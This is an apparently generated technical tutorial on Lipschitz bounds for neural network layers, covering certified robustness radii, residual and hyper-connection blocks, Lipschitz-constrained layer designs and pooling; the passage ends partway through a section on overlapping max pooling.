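# Lipschitz bounds for residual, attention and normalization layers

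## What a Lipschitz bound is and how the bounds of layers combine

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If a neural network has a Lipschitz bound of 5, then moving its input by a distance of 0.1, from any starting point and in any direction, moves its output by at most 0.5. The idea goes back to the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a version of it in 1864 in a study of Fourier series. Machine learning researchers took it up in the 2010s, after they found that image changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier switch its answer. A known Lipschitz bound rules out such switches within a certain distance of an input, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Researchers also use these bounds to stabilize the training of generative models and to build networks that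 can run backwards.

We can't read a trained network's sensitivity directly from its weights, so the usual approach is to bound each layer separately and then combine the layer bounds. This is easy and always valid, but the resulting bound can be far larger than the true sensitivity.

### The constant, the bound and the Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

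$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. A Lipschitz bound is any $K$ that provably satisfies the inequality, however wasteful. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ shows the difference. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, list its constant as 1, while Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it is 1/4. The older figure is still a correct bound, just four times too big.

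Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The function $x^2$ gets steeper without limit as $x$ grows, so no single $K$ works for every pair of inputs. If both inputs must lie between $-R$ and $R$, then $K=2R$ works, and this is the Lipschitz constant of $x^2$ on that set. The local Lipschitz constant at a single point $x$ is the absolute rate of change there, $2|x|$.

For functions of many variables the Jacobian plays the part of the slope. It is the matrix $J_f(x)$ of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the local Lipschitz constant at $x$ is its spectral norm, meaning its largest singular value. On a convex open set $S$ (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) the largest slope gives the constant on the set:

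$$\mathrm{Lip}(f \text{ on } S)=\sup_{x\in S}\|J_f(x)\|_2 .$$

Along the straight line from $y$ to $x$, the output changes by at most the supremum per unit of distance, so the total change is at most the supremum times $\|x-y\|$. Conversely, for two points close enough together along the steepest direction, the ratio of output change to distance can be as close to the supremum as we like.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) states the formula for any open connected set, but it can fail if the set is not convex. For example, a function can rise gently along a C-shaped corridor whose two ends almost meet across the gap. The values at the ends can then be very different even though the ends are close together and the slope is small everywhere. The error does not affect bounds on balls, which are convex.

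Terminology also varies between papers. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses "local Lipschitz constant" for the constant on a set. It also shows that the formula still holds for functions with kinks if one replaces the missing Jacobian at a kink with the averages of nearby Jacobians.

### Linear maps and ReLU

For a linear layer $Wx+b$ the bias $b$ cancels in the difference of two outputs, and what remains is $W(x-y)$. By the definition of the spectral norm this has length at most $\|W\|_2\|x-y\|$, with equality when $x-y$ points along the top singular vector. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is therefore exactly $\|W\|_2$. Take

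$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix has eigenvalues 45 and 5, so $\|W\|_2=\sqrt{45}\approx 6.7$. The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. If we measure vectors by their largest entry instead, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values along a row, which is 9.

Programs usually estimate the spectral norm of a large matrix $W$ by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$ and rescales it. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) provides a correction term that makes the estimate an upper bound with a stated probability.

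ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, never increases the gap between two numbers and preserves the gap between two positive numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Tanh also has constant 1, and GELU, which is common in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13.

### Three rules and the graph

Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz bound $K_f$ and $g$ has Lipschitz bound $K_g$.

*Composition multiplies.* Apply the definition twice:

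$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le K_g\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K_gK_f\|x-y\|.$$

If $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz bounds $K_f$ and $K_g$, then $f+g$ has the bound $K_f+K_g$. By the triangle inequality, the change in $f+g$ between $x$ and $y$ is at most the change in $f$ plus the change in $g$, which is at most $(K_f+K_g)\|x-y\|$.

*Stacking takes the root of the sum of squares.* If a layer outputs $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ side by side as one long vector, the squared change is

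$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2+\|g(x)-g(y)\|^2\le (K_f^2+K_g^2)\|x-y\|^2,$$

so $\sqrt{K_f^2+K_g^2}$ is a bound. With $f(x)=3x$ and $g(x)=4x$ it gives 5, which is exact. When $f$ and $g$ read separate parts of the input, a better bound is available, namely the larger of $K_f$ and $K_g$, because no part of the input change counts twice.

For a plain network of weight matrices with ReLUs in between, the composition rule gives the product of the spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux trace this bound to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They also extended it to any computation that one can draw as a graph without cycles, under the name AutoLip. Give the input node the number 1. Then visit the other nodes in an order in which each comes after the nodes that feed it, and compute

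$$K_v=\sum_{u\to v} c_{uv}\,K_u ,$$

where $c_{uv}$ bounds how fast node $v$ changes when only its input from $u$ moves. The number at the output node is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

One of their examples, with a constant filled in, is $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-3\sin x|$. The node $x/2$ gets the bound 1/2, and the node $3\sin x$ gets 3. The term $\ln(1+e^{x/2})$ has slope at most 1 as a function of $x/2$, so it also gets 1/2. The absolute value gets 1/2 + 3 = 3.5, and the final sum gets 1/2 + 3.5 = 4, which here is also the true Lipschitz constant.

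Expanding the recursion gives a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of the $c_{uv}$ along it. Luo and colleagues prove the bound in this form and present it as new, although AutoLip already covered such graphs. They also recommend cutting the graph at nodes that every path passes through and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, and they describe the result as much tighter. But if each piece is bounded by its own path sum, the product equals the path sum for the whole graph. Cutting tightens the bound only if another method gives a better bound for at least one piece.

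### Why the product overshoots

All three rules use the sizes of changes and ignore their directions. Take two layers with a ReLU in between:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But $A$ stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second, and $B$ undoes both, so the whole map is just ReLU, with constant 1. With ten such pairs in sequence, the bound passes a million while the constant stays at 1. The addition rule can also give a loose bound. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for which the rule gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 instead of 1.

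Trained networks behave much like the toy example. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks with only two inputs, so that they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope. This search slightly underestimates the true constant. They compared its result with the product of norms and with SeqLip, their refinement of that product, which accounts for how the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align.

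| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product of the layers' bounds grows very quickly with depth, while the network's true sensitivity hardly grows. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was 36 million.

Computing the exact constant instead is not realistic. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so an efficient general method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that for three layers, even approximating the constant within any given factor is NP-hard. Their own result concerns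 two-layer networks whose output weights are all non-negative, a restriction that makes some related problems easy. It helps little in the Euclidean norm, where, under a standard assumption, no algorithm does substantially better than checking the network's linear pieces one by one.

### From a bound to a certified radius

Let a classifier compute a vector of scores $F(x)$, one per class, and predict the class $y$ with the highest score. The margin $m$ is the gap between that score and the runner-up. Suppose $F$ has Lipschitz bound $K$, and someone changes the input by $\delta$. Write $\Delta$ for the resulting change in the score vector, so that $\|\Delta\|\le K\|\delta\|$. The lead of class $y$ over any other class $j$ was at least $m$, and it changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_j$. The worst case has one score falling and the other rising by equal amounts, which gives $|\Delta_y-\Delta_j|\le\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$.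 The new lead is therefore at least $m-\sqrt2K\|\delta\|$, and the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius.

If the top two scores are 7 and 4, the margin is 3, and $K=10$ gives a radius of 0.21. For pixel values from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level scale is about 0.004, so this is a modest but real guarantee. With a bound of 36 million, like AlexNet's, the radius is about $6\times10^{-8}$, tens of thousands of times smaller than one step in one pixel. The certificate is still true, but any change to a stored image would be larger than this radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

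The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to $K$, so a small $K$ alone does not make the radius large. Dividing all scores by 100, for example, divides both the margin and the bound by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for a larger ratio directly by adding $\sqrt2\,cK$ to every score except the correct one, where $c$ is the radius they wanted. In a small image classifier with ordinary training, their bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After margin training, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope, and the median radius was 1.02. Part of the bound's looseness therefore comes from the weights that ordinary training produces, and a different training objective can remove it.

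These radii came from a slightly sharper formula. If the last layer is linear with rows $w_j$ and the network before it has bound $K'$, then $K'\|w_y-w_j\|$ can replace $\sqrt2K$ for each other class $j$.

Any such certificate requires a bound that holds on the whole ball around the input. The local constant at $x$ alone is not enough, and a bound that holds only on a set certifies nothing outside that set. The certificate also covers only stability. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the radius.

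### Two norms for sequences

Attention layers take in a sequence $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of $n$ tokens, each a vector with $d$ entries, and there are two common ways to measure its size:

$$\|X\|_F=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|X\|_{\max}=\max_i\|x_i\|.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, which Castin and colleagues use, is the length of the whole sequence written as one long vector. The worst-token norm $\|X\|_{\max}$ is the length of the largest token vector or, for a difference of two sequences, the size of the change in the token that changed most. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst-token norm with each token's length divided by $\sqrt d$. That factor cancels in the Lipschitz constant of any layer that keeps the width $d$.

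Since $\|X\|_{\max}\le\|X\|_F\le\sqrt n\,\|X\|_{\max}$, multiplying a Lipschitz bound in one norm by $\sqrt n$ gives a bound in the other. The constants can differ by this full factor. For example, a layer that copies the first token into all $n$ positions has constant 1 in the worst-token norm and $\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius norm, or 32 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A layer that treats each token separately has the same constant in both norms. A certified radius in the Frobenius norm limits the total change across the sequence, while a worst-token radius allows every token to move by that much at once.

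In a plain network, every layer is a fixed matrix or a fixed function such as ReLU, and the input passes through each layer once. Modern architectures also use residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so by the addition rule each one contributes a factor of one plus the branch's bound. Normalization layers divide by a quantity that depends on the data, and the quotient becomes steep when that quantity is close to zero. Attention multiplies tokens by weights that depend on the tokens, and such a product, like $x^2$, can grow steeper as the inputs grow. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A recurrent network applies one layer at each of $T$ time steps, so that layer's bound enters the product $T$ times.

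## Residual connections and the factor one plus the branch constant

A residual block computes $x+f(x)$ by carrying its input unchanged along a skip path and adding the output of a branch $f$, which usually contains two or three layers. Image classifiers called ResNets made the design popular in the mid-2010s, and transformers use it around every attention and feed-forward layer. A deep residual network chains $M$ blocks, so its Lipschitz bound depends on the bound for each block and on how fast the product of these bounds grows with $M$.

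### Upper and lower bounds for one block

Let the branch have Lipschitz bound $L$ and write $F(x)=x+f(x)$. The identity has Lipschitz constant 1, so the addition rule gives

$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|\le(1+L)\,\|x-y\|.$$

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, bound the Lipschitz constant of each residual block by one plus the constant of its branch. They multiply these factors over successive blocks to get $(1+L_1)(1+L_2)\cdots(1+L_M)$ for the whole chain, where $L_i$ is the constant of the $i$th branch.

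The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound:

$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|\ge\|x-y\|-\|f(x)-f(y)\|\ge(1-L)\,\|x-y\|.$$

If $L<1$, two different inputs never produce the same output. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, used this to build ResNets that can be inverted. Their method recovers $x$ from $y=x+f(x)$ by starting at $x_0=y$ and repeating $x_{k+1}=y-f(x_k)$. Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most $L$, so the sequence converges to the unique solution by Banach's fixed-point theorem. With $f(x)=x/2$ and $y=3$, the sequence 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625, ... converges to 2, which satisfies $2+f(2)=3$. The lower bound also shows that the inverse has Lipschitz bound $1/(1-L)$. Only the branch has to contract, and the block can still stretch distances by up to $1+L$, although Luo and colleagues describe the residual networks themselves as contractions.

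Behrmann and colleagues tested how much this condition reduces accuracy. Each branch contained three convolutions (linear layers that slide a small filter over an image). They scaled each convolution to a spectral norm of about $c$ or less and checked the norms exactly after training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, a 54-block network had an error of 6.69% without the cap, 6.78% with $c=0.9$ and 8.71% with $c=0.5$. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the errors were 23.97%, 24.58% and 29.45%. With the cap, 5 to 20 iterations were enough to reconstruct an image with no visible error. Without it, the inversion failed on both CIFAR sets but happened to work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so $L<1$ is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. Kim and colleagues apply the same condition to attention.

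The same property lets the network serve as a generative model. Computing the probability of an image requires the log-determinant of the Jacobian, and a power series for this quantity converges when $L<1$. The resulting model achieved 3.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), compared with 3.35 for Glow, which was designed specifically for generative modeling.

An invertible network can still have a very large Lipschitz bound. With $c=0.9$, the branch bound is $0.9^3\approx0.73$, so the bound for 54 blocks is $1.73^{54}$, or about 7 trillion. With $c=0.5$, the bound for 54 blocks is about 580.

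### When one plus L is exact

For $f(x)=x$, the residual block $x+f(x)$ computes $2x$. The branch has $L=1$, so the bound $1+L$ is 2, which is exact. For $f(x)=-x$, $L$ and the bound are the same, but the block sends every input to zero, so its true constant is 0. This second block also shows that $L=1$ is not enough for invertibility. No bound that uses only $L$ can be tighter than $1+L$, because $f(x)=Lx$ attains it for every $L$. A tighter bound needs information about the direction in which the branch moves its output.

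At a point where $f$ has Jacobian $J$, the block's local constant is $\|I+J\|_2$. This reaches $1+\|J\|_2$ only if the branch preserves the direction it stretches most. If the branch rotates the plane by 90 degrees, its output is perpendicular to its input, and the constant is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ while the bound is 2. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that alignment is unlikely in practice, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. This is a heuristic, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, not a random one. Even a modest overestimate per block compounds with depth. A chain of 24 rotation blocks has a true constant of $2^{12}=4{,}096$, but the bound is $2^{24}\approx16.8$ million.

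### Growth with depth and two ways to rescale

One remedy is to divide each branch by the number of blocks, so that a block computes $x+\tfrac1M f(x)$. Since $1+t\le e^t$ for every $t$, the bound for the whole chain is then

$$\Big(1+\frac LM\Big)^M\le e^L,$$

however many blocks there are. Another is to take a weighted average of the input and the branch, $(1-\tfrac1M)x+\tfrac1M f(x)$. Each block then has the bound $1+(L-1)/M$, and the chain has a bound of at most $e^{L-1}$. If $L=1$, the bound is exactly 1 at any depth. For $M=24$ blocks the three designs compare as follows.

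| Block | Bound, $L=0.5$ | Bound, $L=1$ | Bound, $L=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+f(x)$ | 16,834 | 16.8 million | 282 billion |
| $x+\frac{1}{24}f(x)$ | 1.64 | 2.66 | 6.83 |
| $\frac{23}{24}x+\frac{1}{24}f(x)$ | 0.60 | 1 | 2.66 |

Dividing the branch by $M$ weakens its effect by the same factor. If a task needs larger changes, ordinary training can undo the scaling by multiplying the branch's last weight matrix by 24. Then $L=24$, the scaled branch has bound 1 again, and the chain's bound returns to 16.8 million. The rescaling therefore only helps if something also limits $L$ during training. The limit has to be fairly strict, because $e^L$ grows quickly. With $L=10$, the 24-block bound is already about 4,300. The rescaling also makes the blocks invertible whenever $L<M$. With $L=1$, the whole chain multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.36 and 2.66.

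The weighted average shrinks the skip path at every block, so after 24 blocks the original input has a weight of only $(23/24)^{24}\approx0.36$. A block whose branch outputs zero now scales its input down, so the branch must learn to reproduce the input if the block is to leave it unchanged. With $L\le1$, the network also cannot increase the distance between any two inputs, and gradients cannot grow during backpropagation. Luo and colleagues describe the resulting loss of expressiveness as gradient norm attenuation. Newhouse and colleagues nevertheless used the weighted average in language models.

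### Using the slopes of the activation

Rescaling changes the network. It's also possible to keep the network and improve the bound, if the branch has a simple enough form. Consider

$$h(x)=Hx+G\,\varphi(Wx),$$

where $H$, $G$ and $W$ are matrices and $\varphi$ applies an activation function to each entry. A standard residual block with one activation layer has $H=I$. Suppose the slope of the activation always lies between $a$ and $b$, with $0\le a\le b$; for ReLU, $a=0$ and $b=1$. The addition and composition rules give $\|H\|+b\,\|G\|\,\|W\|$. They don't use the fact that the slope is never negative, so the same number would have to cover an activation with slopes down to $-b$.

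Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, recover this information by moving the average slope into the linear part. Let $\psi(z)=\varphi(z)-\frac{a+b}2z$. The slopes of $\psi$ lie between $-\frac{b-a}2$ and $\frac{b-a}2$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $\frac{b-a}2$. For ReLU, $\psi(z)=|z|/2$. Substituting gives

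$$h(x)=\Big(H+\frac{a+b}2\,GW\Big)x+G\,\psi(Wx),$$

and the addition rule now yields the bound

$$\Big\|H+\frac{a+b}2\,GW\Big\|+\frac{b-a}2\,\|G\|\,\|W\|.$$

This bound is never worse than the original, because applying the triangle inequality to its first term gives back $\|H\|+b\|G\|\|W\|$. It is better whenever $H$ and $GW$ partly cancel.

For a scalar $x$, the function $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has $H=1$, $G=-1$ and $W=1$. The original bound is $1+1=2$, and the refined bound is $|1-\frac12|+\frac12=1$. The refined bound is exact because the function equals $x$ for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones. For $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the refined bound is $1.5+0.5=2$, which is also exact because the slope is 2 for positive inputs. In the plane, if the branch applies ReLU and then rotates by 90 degrees, the original bound is again 2 and the refined bound is $\sqrt{1.25}+0.5\approx1.618$. This is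 exact too, because where the first coordinate is positive and the second negative, the Jacobian is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose spectral norm equals the refined bound.

For a chain of such layers, multiplying the refined bounds is valid, but Fazlyab and colleagues go further and keep the matrices of successive layers together. Number the layers from 0, write $\hat H_k=H_k+\frac{a+b}2G_kW_k$, and let $m_k$ be a bound on how fast the input of the $k$-th activation changes with the network's input. The product $R_{k,i}=W_k\hat H_{k-1}\cdots\hat H_i$ collects the linear parts between the input of layer $i$ and that activation, with $R_{k,k}=W_k$. Then

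$$m_k=\|R_{k,0}\|+\frac{b-a}2\sum_{j<k}\|R_{k,j+1}G_j\|\,m_j ,$$

starting from $m_0=\|W_0\|$.

The first term measures the combined effect of all the linear parts on the input, so when one layer stretches a direction and the next shrinks it, the stretch no longer counts in full. The sum adds what each activation's remainder can contribute. In the last step, $W_k$ is the identity. For a chain of blocks $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the recursion gives a bound of 1 at every depth. The recursion requires computing a number of matrix norms proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M$, though many of them can be computed in parallel.

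Fazlyab and colleagues measured the gain on plain convolutional networks, which have no skip path ($H=0$). Replacing the layer-by-layer product with the refined bound reduced the factor $\sqrt2K$ in the certified radius from 2,760 to 420 on MNIST, from 140 to 23 on CIFAR-10, and from 2,057 to 60 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They had trained these networks to make the refined bound small, which favours it in the comparison. At a radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the refined bound certified correct predictions on 63% of the images, while the layer-by-layer product certified barely 1%.

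### A linear branch

Hu and colleagues take the activation out of the branch altogether. Their LiResNet ("linear ResNet") uses blocks of the form

$$x+Wx=(I+W)x,$$

where $W$ is a convolution, and applies the activation after the addition. The block's Lipschitz constant is exactly $\|I+W\|_2$, which power iteration can estimate. For $W=I$ this gives 2, and for $W=-I$ it gives 0, so the cancellation that $1+L$ misses is fully accounted for. In code, adding the identity to a convolution just means adding 1 to the central entry of the filter that connects each channel to itself.

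Since $I+W$ is itself a convolution, the block is no more expressive than an ordinary convolution. Its advantage is in training, where the explicit skip path helps gradients pass through many layers. Hu and colleagues compared three designs on CIFAR-10, all with 256 channels and the same training loss. The numbers are the percentages of test images that the network classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14.

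| Blocks | No skip path | Standard residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

At 6 blocks, networks with standard residual blocks did worse than networks without a skip path, and adding depth did not help them. This fits the view that the loose $1+L$ bound forces training to suppress the branches. The linear blocks improved slightly with depth, but they have no nonlinear layers inside the branch. The bound for the whole network is also still a product of norms, so it does not account for cancellation between consecutive blocks.

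### Subtracting the branch

A nonlinear branch can also have a tight bound if its weights have the right structure. The convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

and has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for every choice of $W$ and $b$. The reason is short. The Jacobian is

$$I-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top SW,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the ReLU slopes, each 0 or 1. The matrix $W^\top SW$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$. The Jacobian is therefore symmetric with eigenvalues between $1-2=-1$ and 1, and its spectral norm is at most 1. With a plus sign the eigenvalues would lie between 1 and 3, and the constant could be 3. The minus sign makes the branch pull against the skip path, and the factor 2 is the most it can pull before the result overshoots. For a single number with $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$.

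The slope-shift bound alone would not have been enough here. If $W$ is the row $(1,0)$, the layer maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-|x_1|,x_2)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The slope-shift bound is 2 because it adds two terms that each equal 1, even though they act on different coordinates.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, replaces the single number $\|W\|_2^2$ with a separate scale for each hidden unit. In the version that Brau and colleagues list, it computes

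$$x-2W D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b),$$

where $D$ is diagonal and its $i$-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $W^\top W$. This choice keeps $WD^{-1}W^\top$ between 0 and 1 in the same sense, so the argument for CPL carries over. It also avoids computing a spectral norm, and a hidden unit with small weights isn't scaled down just because another unit has large ones.

Both layers use the same matrix twice, once transposed, and have only one activation layer in the branch. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, extended the approach to branches with several inner layers. They found that the strict conditions this required suppressed the nonlinear part and made the network almost linear. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that stacking many layers of this type can shrink differences too much, because the true constant of each layer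 may be below 1.

### Certified accuracy of these designs

Hu and colleagues compared LiResNet with published results for CPL and SLL, again at a radius of 36/255. Fazlyab and colleagues used the slope-shift bound to train a small network without a skip path, and reported results at the same radius. The table shows the percentage of test images that are classified correctly and certified.

| Method | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
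|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-shift training | small | 64.2 | – | 18.0 | – |
| CPL | 236 million | 64.4 | – | – | – |
| SLL | 236 million | 65.8 | 36.5 | 23.2 | – |
| LiResNet | 49 million (ImageNet: 86 million) | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet with generated training images | 49 million | 70.1 | 41.5 | 33.6 | – |

Hu and colleagues were the first to report deterministic certificates for ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. They checked all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. The network's ordinary accuracy was only 45.6%, so the certificate came with a large loss of accuracy. Randomized smoothing, a competing method, had certified more ImageNet images at the same radius, but its certificates hold only with a stated probability and need about 100,000 extra evaluations per image.

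These results are from 2023, and the rows don't isolate the effect of the block design. LiResNet also used a new training loss that increases the margin over all wrong classes at once. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their own 49-million-parameter architecture, certified accuracy dropped to 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that much of SLL's published performance comes from the size of the network.

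### Several residual streams

Some recent language models replace the single skip path with several parallel ones. This design, called hyper-connections, keeps $s$ vectors of width $d$ for each token, usually with $s=4$. Collect these streams as the rows of a matrix $X$. One layer computes

$$X\;\mapsto\;AX+q\,f(p^\top X),$$

where the $s\times s$ matrix $A$ mixes the streams, the vector $p$ combines them into one input for the branch, and the vector $q$ distributes the branch's output among them. If $A$, $p$ and $q$ are fixed, the addition rule gives the bound $\|A\|_2+\|p\|\,\|q\|\,L$. With a single stream and all three equal to 1, this is $1+L$ again.

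The skip path now multiplies the streams by a new matrix $A$ at every layer, and the product of these matrices can grow. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek observed this in a model with 27 billion parameters, as reported in *mHC* (2025). The largest absolute row or column sum of the product, which would be 1 for an ordinary skip path, peaked at about 3,000. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each $A$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. DeepSeek's V4 model uses this design, according to *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026).

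A doubly stochastic matrix has spectral norm 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, it is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Each permutation only reorders the streams and has norm 1, so the average has norm at most 1. The matrix also leaves a vector of equal entries unchanged, so its norm is exactly 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are doubly stochastic, so the skip path stays at norm 1 through any number of layers, as *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) also notes.

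The constraint does little to limit the branch's contribution to the bound. In mHC the entries of $p$ lie between 0 and 1 and those of $q$ between 0 and 2, so with four streams $\|p\|\|q\|$ can approach $2\times4=8$, and the bound for a layer is $1+8L$. The lower bound also disappears. A matrix with all entries equal to 1/4 is doubly stochastic, but it replaces every stream with the average, so a small $L$ no longer guarantees that the layer is invertible.

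In practice the matrices are only approximately doubly stochastic. DeepSeek's implementation runs 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the columns and rows of a positive matrix. Xie and colleagues report that the largest row or column sum of the full product reached about 1.6. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, found larger errors. In a 24-layer network, column sums of the product differed from 1 by up to 220%. In their $3\times3$ example, 20 rounds produce a matrix whose first two rows are both $(0.91,\ 0.045,\ 0.045)$ and whose third row is $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$. Its first column sums to 1.82 (the paper misprints this as 1.92), and its spectral norm is about 1.29.

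The skip path's norm is still bounded at any depth. The procedure ends by rescaling the rows, so each matrix has row sums of 1 up to rounding, and a product of such matrices does too. With $s$ streams, no column of the product can sum to more than $s$. The squared spectral norm of a non-negative matrix is at most its largest row sum times its largest column sum, so the skip path's norm is at most $\sqrt s$. For four streams this bound is 2, twice the intended value.

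Yang and Gao remove the error by computing $A$ directly as a weighted average of all 24 permutations of four streams. In their small language models, this method matched or nearly matched the loss of mHC, but eight streams would need 40,320 permutations. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) instead fixes the spectral norm of $A$ at 1, which permits a larger set of matrices.

None of these versions gives the skip path a Lipschitz constant of 1, because mHC computes $A$ from the streams. The skip path is therefore $A(X)X$, and its derivative contains an extra term for the change in $A$. Suppose two streams hold 10 and 0, and a change of 0.1 in the input switches $A$ from the identity to the matrix that swaps the streams. Both matrices have norm 1, but the output moves from $(10,0)$ to $(0,10)$, a distance of about 14. The norm of $A$ limits the size of the output, which addresses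 the signal growth DeepSeek wanted to prevent. A Lipschitz bound would also have to limit how fast $A$ changes with $X$, which depends on the learned weights that produce $A$.

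## Max pooling and average pooling

Convolutional image classifiers, with or without skip paths, also contain pooling layers, which shrink the image. A pooling layer moves a small square window across each channel (one of the parallel images that a convolution outputs) and replaces the values in the window with a single number. Max pooling takes the largest value and average pooling takes the mean. The kernel size $k$ is the side length of the window, and the stride $s$ is the number of positions it moves at each step. Neither layer has trained weights, so their Lipschitz constants depend only on the geometry of the windows.

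### Max pooling with separate windows

Let $x$ and $y$ be two possible contents of the same window. Suppose that $x$ has the larger maximum, and that $x_j$ is its largest entry. Then

$$\max_i x_i-\max_i y_i = x_j-\max_i y_i\le x_j-y_j\le\max_i|x_i-y_i|\le\|x-y\|.$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum of $y$ is at least $y_j$. This proof, which Tsuzuku and colleagues also use, shows that the maximum over one window is 1-Lipschitz.

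If the stride is at least as large as the kernel, the windows don't overlap, so each entry of the image belongs to at most one window. The whole max-pooling layer then has the same Lipschitz bound as a single window, which is 1, by the stacking rule for functions that depend on separate parts of the input. Raising the largest entry of one window by some amount raises that window's output by the same amount, so the constant is exactly 1.

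### What overlap changes

With a smaller stride, one entry can be the maximum of several windows. Let $N$ be the largest number of windows that contain any one entry. The squared change of the output is a sum over windows, which can now count the squared change of an entry up to $N$ times, so the bound becomes $\sqrt N$. An image that is zero except for one positive entry lying in $N$ windows attains this bound, because raising that entry by 1 raises $N$ outputs by 1 each and moves the output by $\sqrt N$.

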